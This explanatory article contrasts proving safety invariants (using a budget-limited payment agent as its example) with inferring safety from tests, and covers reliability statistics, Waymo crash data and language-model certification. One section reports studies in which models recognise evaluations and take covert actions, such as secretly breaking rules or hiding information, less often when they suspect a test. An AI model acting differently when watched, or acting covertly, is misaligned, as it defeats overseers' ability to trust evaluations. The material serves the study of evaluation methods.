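# Proving safety invariants versus inferring safety from behaviour

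## What is a safety invariant, and how does it become something to prove?

People can support a claim that a computer system is safe in two broad ways. In behavioural inference, they observe a sample of the system's behaviour, in tests and in use, and infer from the absence of trouble that it will continue to behave safely. In formal verification, they state exactly what must never happen and prove mathematically that it cannot. Much of formal verification relies on safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state a system can reach. For example, a safety invariant of a railway signalling system is that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track.

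A proof covers all behaviours of a system model, which is a mathematical description of a program, machine or environment, while a test covers some behaviours of the real system. The goal is a statement about all behaviours of the real system, which neither approach provides alone.

Computer scientists worked out the proof method in the late 1960s, partly out of dissatisfaction with testing. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) describes how a programmer usually tries a program on particular cases, changes it when the results are wrong, and after a fair variety of successes "believes that it will always work". Hoare observed that all the consequences of running a program in a given environment follow, in principle, from its text, so one can deduce them instead of testing a sample of cases.

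### States, steps and traces

Deducing anything about a system requires a mathematical description of it. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) recommends a very simple one, the state machine. It consists of a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and a relation that specifies which pairs of states are permitted steps from one state to the next. Each state gives a value to every variable.

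Suppose a software agent buys things on a user's behalf with a budget of 100. Payments take time: the agent first commits to a purchase, and the merchant collects the money later. Two variables are enough to describe this, both of them whole numbers that never fall below zero. *Spent* is the money that has left the account. *Pending* is the money the agent has promised and nobody has yet collected. Both start at 0, and there are two kinds of step:

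- **Reserve n.** The agent commits to a purchase of n (at least 1), and pending rises by n. A guard, which is a condition the program checks first, decides whether the step may go ahead.
- **Settle m.** A merchant collects m, which is at least 1 and at most pending. Pending falls by m and spent rises by m.

A trace is a sequence of states that begins at a starting state and moves by permitted steps. A state is reachable if some trace leads to it. A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a system must or must not do. This agent's specification is that spent ≤ 100 in every reachable state. If the agent meets this specification, "spent ≤ 100" is an invariant of the agent.

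We cannot establish this by checking every trace, because there are infinitely many. Programs that do several things at once are even harder to check, since their steps can interleave in an enormous number of orders. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave this as the reason that such programs cannot be tested exhaustively and that unproved ones would probably contain "subtle errors, resulting in occasional mysterious program failures".

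### Two obligations in place of endless traces

The way round the endless traces is induction, the same principle that proves a statement about all whole numbers from a first case and a rule for getting from each number to the next. Write I for the condition, s for a state and s′ for the state after one step. Two statements are then enough:

1. Init(s) ⇒ I(s). Every starting state satisfies the condition.
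2. I(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′). Any permitted step from a state that satisfies the condition ends in a state that satisfies it.

If both are true, no trace can break the condition, however long it runs, because no step could break it. Each is a proof obligation, a logical statement that someone must prove before the system counts as meeting its specification. A condition for which both hold is an inductive invariant.

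In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), the American computer scientist Robert Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart. Each box had a "verification condition" requiring that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is true as well. If the proposition at the start is true, it follows by induction on the number of commands executed that each later proposition is true whenever the program reaches it. Hoare applied the method to program text. One of his examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as r is at least y. The equation x = r + y × q is true at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it. When the loop ends, r is also smaller than y. This proves, without testing any divisions, that q and r are correct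 for every x and y on which the program finishes.

Lamport extended Floyd's method to several processes running together. His first example was a producer that puts messages into a buffer that can hold b messages, and a consumer that takes them out. The invariant was that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he credited the fundamental idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft.

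Now try the payment agent. Let the guard on each reservation be the one a programmer might write first, spent + n ≤ 100, and let I be spent ≤ 100. The starting state passes, since 0 ≤ 100. The second obligation splits into one part for each kind of step, which is how verifiers usually handle it in practice. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches*, point out that the split lets a failure direct the engineer to a particular step and a particular invariant. Reserving leaves spent alone, so that part holds. Settling requires this:

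spent ≤ 100 and m ≤ pending ⇒ spent + m ≤ 100

This is false, because nothing limits pending. With spent = 60, pending = 60 and m = 60, the left side is true and the agent ends up having spent 120. Values like these, which make the condition true before the step and false after it, are a counterexample. By itself a counterexample of this kind concerns one step only, and one still has to ask whether the agent can ever get into the state where that step begins. Here it can:

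| Step | Guard | Spent | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 | 0 |
| reserve 60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100, passes | 0 | 60 |
| reserve 60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100, passes | 0 | 120 |
| settle 60 | | 60 | 60 |
| settle 60 | | 120 | 0 |

The guard counts only money already spent, so it misses money that has been promised but not yet paid. Designers of software for AI agents know this problem. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects an operation that doesn't fit within the remaining budget but sets nothing aside for one that does, from a durable reservation, which holds the amount until the real cost is known. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has the agent record an amount before it issues the payment instruction, because if it waited for the receipt, the instruction would be uncovered until then.

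### Which tests would find the fault

If every test in a suite makes one reservation and settles it in full before making the next, pending is 0 each time the program evaluates the guard. The faulty guard and a correct one give the same answer when pending is 0. The fault appears only in states that these tests never reach, so running more of them cannot reveal it.

Something very similar happens to real agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports and requests about overspending from public issue trackers for agent-building software, 11 of which concern budgets that an agent shares out among sub-agents. Khan reproduced the fault with three sub-agents running at once under a shared budget of 60 units, each calling a commercial large language model. Each sub-agent checked the budget, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checks passed before any cost was recorded,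 and each call cost 23 units, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 trials. In another 30 trials, the program reserved an estimated 31 units for each call, and a lock allowed only one reservation at a time. The second reservation no longer fitted within the budget, and none of these trials overspent.

The model's settings made the runs nearly identical, so 30 out of 30 demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often the fault would occur in service. Two other results in the same work show how tests can miss such a fault. With a single agent, a four-line counter never went over budget in 30 trials, so a developer who tested only that arrangement would have had no reason to doubt it. When Khan varied the budget, the unlocked version overspent only where three calls cost more than the budget allowed, and the same faulty code passed with a budget of 69 or 100.

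### An invariant that is true and still fails

The repair is to count pending money in the guard on reservations: spent + pending + n ≤ 100. With that change, no trace of the agent overspends, so "spent ≤ 100" is now a true invariant. The proof still fails at the obligation for settling, because that obligation does not include the guard on reservations. A checker might now report the state spent = 50, pending = 80. This state satisfies spent ≤ 100, but settling the 80 takes spent to 130.

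Under the old guard the agent could have reached this state by spending 50 and then reserving 40 twice. Under the new one it can't, because the two amounts add up to 130 and no reservation can take the sum past 100. But the induction step must hold for any state that satisfies the condition, in Lamport's words "even a state that can't be reached in any execution of the program". A state like 50 and 80 is a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a state is not a problem when the invariant is true, because it must then be unreachable. Otherwise an execution could reach it and break the invariant in one more step.

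The proof still needs a condition strong enough to exclude those states. The condition J, defined as spent + pending ≤ 100, excludes them and makes the whole proof short.

- **Start:** 0 + 0 ≤ 100.
- **Reserve n:** the new sum is spent + pending + n, and the guard has just established that this is at most 100.
- **Settle m:** the new sum is (spent + m) + (pending − m), which equals the old sum.
- **J implies I:** pending is never below zero, so if spent + pending ≤ 100 then spent ≤ 100.

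The last line depends on pending never being negative. If pending could be −50, the agent could have spent 150 and J would still be true. A real program has to enforce the model's assumptions, and the payment ledger in *TrustBound* (2026) does so by rejecting negative amounts, non-integers and numbers too large for its database before it writes anything. If a designer later lets the agent cancel a reservation, that new step adds one more case to prove, and the existing cases don't have to change.

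J is an inductive strengthening of I, and most of the thinking goes into finding it. A usable J must include every reachable state and exclude every forbidden one, and no step may lead out of it. Su and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small circuit that adds three inputs in two different orders and stores the results in registers d1 and d2. The invariant d1 = d2 is true but not inductive, because the new values come from four intermediate registers, r1 to r4, which the invariant leaves unconstrained. Adding the condition r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 makes the invariant inductive. A person reading the circuit can see at once that this condition holds, since both sides are the sum of the same three inputs. IC3, a leading automatic method, builds its conditions out of single bits, and the number of clauses needed to express this one that way grows exponentially with the width of the registers.

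Su and colleagues therefore had a large language model propose helper conditions, and a checker tested each proposal and returned the counterexamples. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the final set of conditions still has to satisfy the same two obligations. They used this method to prove that two processor designs comply with the RISC-V instruction set, which had not been managed with existing model checkers. The proofs used simplified stand-ins for the multiplication and division instructions.

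Groups of computers use protocols such as Paxos and Raft to agree on a shared record. A single inductive invariant for such a protocol can become so intricate that even checking it is hard. In *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026) divide safety proofs for these protocols into a chain of smaller ones. They start from incremental induction, in which one proves a simple invariant first and may then assume it while proving the next.

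### How computers discharge the obligations

Floyd imagined a program that would do much of this work. The programmer would supply propositions at the entrances and one in each innermost loop, and the program would fill in the others and attempt the proofs. Several families of tools now exist, and they divide the work between person and machine differently.

A model checker explores the states themselves. The corrected payment agent has 5,151 reachable states, one for each pair of amounts that add up to 100 or less, so a program can prove the invariant by visiting them all and finding that none exceeds the budget. Nobody has to think of J. For the faulty agent, pending can grow without limit, so the search would never finish, but it would find the overspending trace within a few steps. The main obstacle is the state explosion problem, in which the number of states grows exponentially with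 the number of variables. Bounded model checking copes by looking only at traces up to a fixed length, so it is good at finding faults but can't prove their absence unless longer traces are known not to matter. IC3 avoids enumerating states by constructing an inductive invariant piece by piece. Su and colleagues report that, even with such methods, 46 cases in the 2025 hardware model checking competition were left unsolved by every tool that entered.

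An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a single formula true. To prove an obligation, we give the solver the obligation's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the obligation holds. For the settling step, the solver searches for values that satisfy spent + pending ≤ 100 and m ≤ pending while (spent + m) + (pending − m) > 100. There are none, so the obligation holds. It would also hold for a budget of a billion, where checking every state would be impractical. If we use the weaker condition I instead, the solver finds a counterexample, such as 50 and 80. On harder formulas, a solver may run out of time, leaving it unknown whether the obligation is true.

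In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small proof checker confirms each step. Verification languages such as Dafny, F\* and Verus automate more of the work. The programmer writes the conditions next to the code, the tool generates the proof obligations, and a solver proves the routine ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the trade-off: more automation makes proofs quicker to write but narrows the range of mathematics they can express. In every case, the result holds for the real system only if the tool's trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not cover, is correct.

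### Safety and liveness

A payment agent that refuses every purchase always satisfies the invariant, and the proof is trivial because spent stays at 0. The invariant is a safety property, which states that something will not happen. The agent lacks a different kind of property, called a liveness property, which states that something must happen, for example that every reservation is eventually settled or cancelled. Lamport named both kinds in a 1977 paper.

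Those descriptions stayed informal for some years. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. P is a safety property if every execution outside P contains a point of no return:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the execution σ. Once the payment agent has spent 120, no later action can make the trace satisfy the budget limit. By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in this sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

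Under these definitions, we can tell from a finite log that an agent has broken a safety property, because the violation happens at an identifiable step. We can't do the same for a liveness property, because a reservation that hasn't settled yet may still settle later. In practice, people get around this by adding a deadline. "Every reservation settles within ten steps" is a safety property, and a reservation still unsettled at the eleventh step has violated it.

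A safety proof uses an invariant, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever, an argument Floyd used to show that programs terminate. If the payment agent stops making reservations and merchants keep collecting, pending falls by at least 1 with each collection and must reach 0. Proving an invariant does not prove termination. In Hoare's division program, the proof of x = r + y × q is valid even when y is 0, although the loop then subtracts nothing and never ends. Concentrating on safety alone can also do damage. Wang and colleagues describe an automated tool used to repair a model of a sorting procedure so that its proof obligations would pass. The tool added guards so strict that they in effect required the list to be sorted already, and the procedure could get stuck.

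An invariant concerns single states, whereas a safety property may concern the order of events. Lamport notes that this is less restrictive than it seems, because adding variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. For example, one rule might be that the agent must never pay a merchant the user has not first approved. The variables spent and pending record nothing about merchants. If we add a list of the merchants the user has ever approved and another of those the agent has paid, and each payment step checks the approved list, the rule becomes an ordinary invariant that every paid merchant is on the approved list.

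### All behaviours of a model, some behaviours of a machine

The proof of J covers every sequence of reservations and settlements, in any order and of any size. But it applies to a model that tracks two whole numbers, in which the settling step prevents a merchant from collecting more than the agent has reserved. Some payment providers allow a charge to exceed its limit by a tolerance. For these providers, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* specifies that the program must record the limit plus the tolerance. Without that adjustment, an agent could overspend even though the proof is valid. Hoare similarly wrote in 1969 that his proofs hold provided that the implementation of the programming language conforms to the axioms.

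Khan's work includes both a proof and observations of behaviour. The proof shows that an abstract machine keeps total spending within the cap, under listed assumptions. One assumption is that the provider never bills for more output than the caller allowed. This fails for AI models whose hidden reasoning is billed beyond that limit, so Khan excludes them from the result. Khan leaves open the conjecture that the compiled program preserves the abstract machine's guarantees. The evidence on that point is observational, from 382 sessions with live providers, none of which exceeded the cap.

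## How much safety can be inferred from observed behaviour?

None of Khan's 382 live sessions exceeded the spending cap, which suggests that overspending is rare. If every session has the same probability p of exceeding the cap, regardless of what happens in other sessions, the probability that n sessions in a row all stay within it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, a run of 382 clean sessions would happen about three times in a billion. If p were 0.1%, it would happen about 68% of the time, so a clean run gives little reason to doubt that value.

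By convention, statisticians often rule out a value of p if it would have given the observed run a chance of 5% or less. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, we therefore need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the condition becomes approximately p ≥ 3/n. After n clean trials, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, which is 0.8% for 382 sessions. Khan's result is consistent with an agent that never overspends or one that overspends about once in 130 sessions.

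The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the test.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never establish that there are none. The 3/n bound is consistent with this, since it never reaches zero. But it does let testers establish that failures are rare, and how rare depends on the number of tests.

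A small failure rate can still mean many failures. Suppose a service used a billion times a day has passed a million independent trials. The bound is 3 in a million, which allows 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean trials. The service is used that many times in three days, so observing it in use could test this bound quickly, but would expose users to any failures.

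### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need far lower failure rates. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour as a requirement for flight-control computers. The table applies the same calculation to this target and to several easier ones. For 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
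|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | 4,600 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 46,000 uses |
| 1 in a million uses | 3 million uses | 4.6 million uses |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways an engineer might try to avoid the problem in the last row. They used a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure on a single test unit would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than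 ten.

Developers usually repair faults as they find them, and the failure rate usually falls as they do. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance that one program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission target allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet that target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of those bugs would take an average of 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs in the experiment, this average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

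Debugging slows down like this because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. Littlewood cites data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing in the program's history limits how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical software, he therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair.

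Tests that run faster than real time help if the system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Someone must also check whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

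Hardware engineers achieve very low failure rates by installing spare copies. If two units each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm that two programs written by separate teams fail independently at such low failure rates. Littlewood reports that separately written programs in experiments from the 1980s did not fail independently, partly because designers tend to make similar mistakes. Some inputs are also harder than others for any program, so if one program has failed on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

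### What a clean record says about the future

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route. They asked how confident an observer should be about the future after watching a system run without failure. According to Littlewood, they found that after t₀ hours without a failure, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that the system will run for another t₀ hours without one.

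This follows from a short calculation. Let λ be the system's unknown failure rate per hour, and begin by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. At rate λ, the probability of surviving t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). After the clean run, each value of λ is plausible in proportion to that number. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over all values of λ gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

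When t equals t₀, this is one half. For a ten-hour flight to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, t₀ must be about 10 billion hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached.

The argument's weak point is its starting assumption about the failure rate. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low rate, such as a simple design or a long record of similar systems, can claim more from the same failure-free run. But the additional confidence comes from those reasons, so they need evidence of their own. Littlewood doubts that the reasons usually given are strong enough. Good development practice, for example, is some evidence of the average reliability of the programs it produces, but much weaker evidence of the reliability of any one program.

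The limit applies to what people can demonstrate before a system enters service. Software may well be more reliable than anyone can show in advance. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft vindicated the safety claims engineers had made for them.

### Targets within reach of testing

Many safety functions have much easier reliability targets than flight control. For a protection system, which acts only when something goes wrong, Littlewood's figures are that about 4,600 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻³ or lower, and about 46,000 give the same confidence for 10⁻⁴. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who decline to put a number on software's reliability can end up improving the wrong part of a system.

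In his example, software and a mechanical part back each other up, and the system fails if both of them fail or if a third part fails. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes enter an implausibly small failure rate for software, such as 10⁻³¹. The third part then appears to be the main source of risk, so they work on that. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the backed-up pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third part, and they should work on the pair instead. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for this decision.

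Ashmore also reports that a simple test program for one control algorithm ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including checking that each answer was right. At that speed, a single core would complete the 4.61 million tests for a one-in-a-million claim in about four hours. Some software is small enough to test completely. If a program's inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, there are 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, and a 32-core machine could try them all within a day. If the program also keeps no memory between inputs, those tests cover everything it can do, so there is no need to infer its behaviour from a sample.

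For software that runs continuously, Ashmore largely agrees with Butler and Finelli. The 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which he describes as stretching the bounds of plausibility. His other figures assume that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, that each input occurs as often in the tests as in service, and that an automatic check can detect a wrong answer.

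The second of these conditions can be hard to meet even for a nuclear power station. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B in England had an original target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Littlewood reports that the testing during its evaluation was intensive but did not reflect the mix of demands the software would face in operation, so the results could not directly support a reliability figure. Experts combined them with an analysis of the code and evidence about how the developers had worked, and agreed that all this supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the wider plant found that 10⁻³ was enough. Engineers carried out a statistical test on the scale of 46,000 demands after the plant was licensed.

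### Driverless cars on city streets

Observation works best when failures are common enough to count and the claim is a comparison. In the cities where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a fleet can show that it does better without driving billions of miles. Waymo's published analysis covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

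The main difficulty is making the comparison fair. The human figure comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also adjusts the human figure upwards, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment probably doesn't produce much of the result, since the reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deploys, where Waymo makes no such adjustment.

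The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, has checked the comparison independently, using older data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used crash reports that companies had filed with the US government, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

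These two analyses are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven. Deaths are so much rarer than injuries that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare them separately. The benefit also varies by situation. There were 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. None of the cities has much snow. The analysis also combines every version of the software since the service began, so the current version may be better or worse than the average. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release.

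### A closed lane on the freeway

The comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. Waymo had expanded its driverless service onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

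None of this contradicts the injury figures, because a low crash rate on city streets is not evidence of how the cars respond to a closed freeway lane. The incidents also don't establish that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, since nobody has enough miles to make that comparison.

The choice of what to count also matters. These incidents endangered road workers, but because nobody was hurt, they would not have added to the injury figures even if they had happened on a city street. A specification such as "the car never enters a closed construction zone" would have classed each entry as a violation, whether or not a crash followed.

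The problem had also persisted after at least one attempt to fix it. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and corrective actions had followed. Littlewood's advice to start counting again after each repair applies here, because incident-free freeway miles from before a repair cannot show that the repair worked.

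### When the system is an AI model

An AI model such as a large language model makes the assumptions behind the 3/n bound harder to satisfy. Even the instruction to test the model as people will use it is easy to get wrong. A language model usually chooses each word at random from several likely candidates, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Many evaluations remove this randomness by always taking the most likely next word, which produces one fixed answer per prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) examines what such evaluations miss. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability q, then the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

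1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q = 1%, the fixed answer may well be harmless, and the prompt will then pass however often the evaluator repeats the test. But if 100 users send the same prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one receives a harmful answer. In the experiments, this hidden share of the risk was especially large in the stronger models with more safety training. Their most likely answer was seldom harmful, so most of their remaining risk came from prompts that had passed.

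Independence is a particular problem for AI agents because each step they take affects the next. If everything in a session depends on how it began, a thousand steps recorded in ten long sessions may amount to only about ten independent trials, and ten clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 26%. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list as open problems both estimating bounds from such dependent records and keeping a guarantee valid as conditions of use drift away from those in which it was established. Conditions can drift without any change to the agent's AI model, for instance when users give the agent a new tool or a new kind of task. When the developer does change the model, Littlewood's rule for repaired programs would reset the count of clean trials to zero.

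The bound also describes an average over inputs, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose one ordinary prompt in ten million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A random sample of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but an attacker who finds one can keep sending it, and the model may then fail close to 100% of the time. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes such isolated failures as inevitable when the number of possible inputs is so large. It is worth including known attacks in the trials, but the resulting bound applies only to attacks like those.

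### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often pick up on signs that a conversation is artificial, whereas a flight computer that receives the same inputs in a laboratory and in the air cannot tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured models' ability to detect evaluations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked AI models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Models and people both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

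Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% after training. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the experimenters increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect recognition of the test, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

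Both experiments used 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The statistical problem does not depend on those figures. Tests measure the probability of harm when the model classifies its situation as a test, but safety in use depends on the probability of harm when it does not. If the two probabilities differ, more trials of the same kind make the estimate of the first more precise without measuring the second. Records of real use avoid much of this problem but are available only after release.

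### Statistical certification of language models

The most careful way to infer a language model's safety from its behaviour starts by stating exactly which inputs the claim covers. Lumos is a programming language for specifying those inputs. An evaluator writes a short program that describes a set of scenarios and how likely each one is. The program draws scenarios at random, turns each into a prompt, sends it to the model and records whether the response was acceptable. It draws each scenario separately from the same distribution, so the trials are independent by design.

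C3LLM is a 2025 framework for certifying the safety of whole conversations. It takes a set of questions that invite harmful answers and links those that are close in meaning. Each conversation follows a random path along these links without repeating a question. The model answers each question with the earlier conversation as context, and the conversation counts as a failure if any answer is harmful. Chaudhary and colleagues show that a Lumos program can express the same test, so an evaluator can change the questions or the way paths are chosen without rewriting the rest.

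After n conversations with k failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence range for the true failure probability. The upper end is the highest probability at which k or fewer failures would still have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The lower end is the lowest probability at which k or more failures would have that chance. For example, 20 failures in 1,000 conversations give a range from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If there are no failures and the whole 5% allowance is put at the upper end, the method gives the 3/n bound again.

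Some of the clearest results from Lumos are lower limits on how often a model fails. Qwen-VL, which takes images as well as text, had at least a 90% probability of responding incorrectly or unsafely in driving scenarios with right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when the prompts were designed to extract it. The second result came from combining random prompts with BEAVER, a tool that calculates limits on what the model may answer to each prompt.

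A lower limit on the failure rate is useful even if the test scenarios are unrealistic, because it shows that the fault exists and that those scenarios trigger it often. An upper limit, which a safety claim needs, is only as relevant as the distribution of scenarios used to estimate it. Two evaluators can correctly certify upper limits of 0.1% and 30% for the same model if one uses everyday questions and the other uses attacks. Neither limit covers kinds of questions that both evaluators left out.

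An upper limit on the rate of harmful answers also depends on how accurately a person or program judges the responses. If an automatic judge misses half of the harmful answers, a certified limit of 1% corresponds to a true limit of about 2%. The certificate applies only to one version of a model with fixed settings, including those that control how randomly it chooses words.

Chaudhary and colleagues consider this kind of certification the strongest guarantee attainable for language models in real use. They argue that methods which analyse a network's internal calculations do not scale to such models and require internal parameters that the owners of the leading models keep private. Certification from outside requires only sending prompts and reading responses, so it works equally well on models of any size or design.

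Safety bounds inferred from observed behaviour weaken when an agent has to do many things correctly in a row. Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's safety into separate checks on its plan, its surroundings and its movements, each with its own probability of success. If each check succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, all three succeed with a probability of at least 97%, because the chances of failure add up to at most 3%. But if a task has 100 steps, each with a failure probability of at most 0.3%, the whole task could fail up to 30% of the time. Establishing that 0.3% limit takes about 1,000 clean trials of a step. Lowering the task's limit to 0.3% would take about 100,000 clean trials for each kind of step. An inductive invariant doesn't weaken with the number of steps, because its proof covers a task of any length.

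## What changes when a test is restated as a theorem?

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to look for crashes or other failures. Few other methods observe ordinary software so intensively. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call for common jobs such as decompressing a file. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library. The fuzzer runs the harness repeatedly with different bytes, and a crash usually indicates a bug.

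In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, put these harnesses to a new use by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, prove that they never crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries.

Suppose a fuzzer has tried n inputs, b₁ to bₙ, without a failure. Write e for whatever the operating system did during a run, such as where it placed the program's data in memory. The fuzzer has established n separate facts:

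ok(b₁, e₁), ok(b₂, e₂), …, ok(bₙ, eₙ)

The theorem is a single statement:

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, and every response e that the model of the operating system allows, ok(b, e)

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) defines "ok" to mean that the program terminates normally, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try a noticeable share of them.

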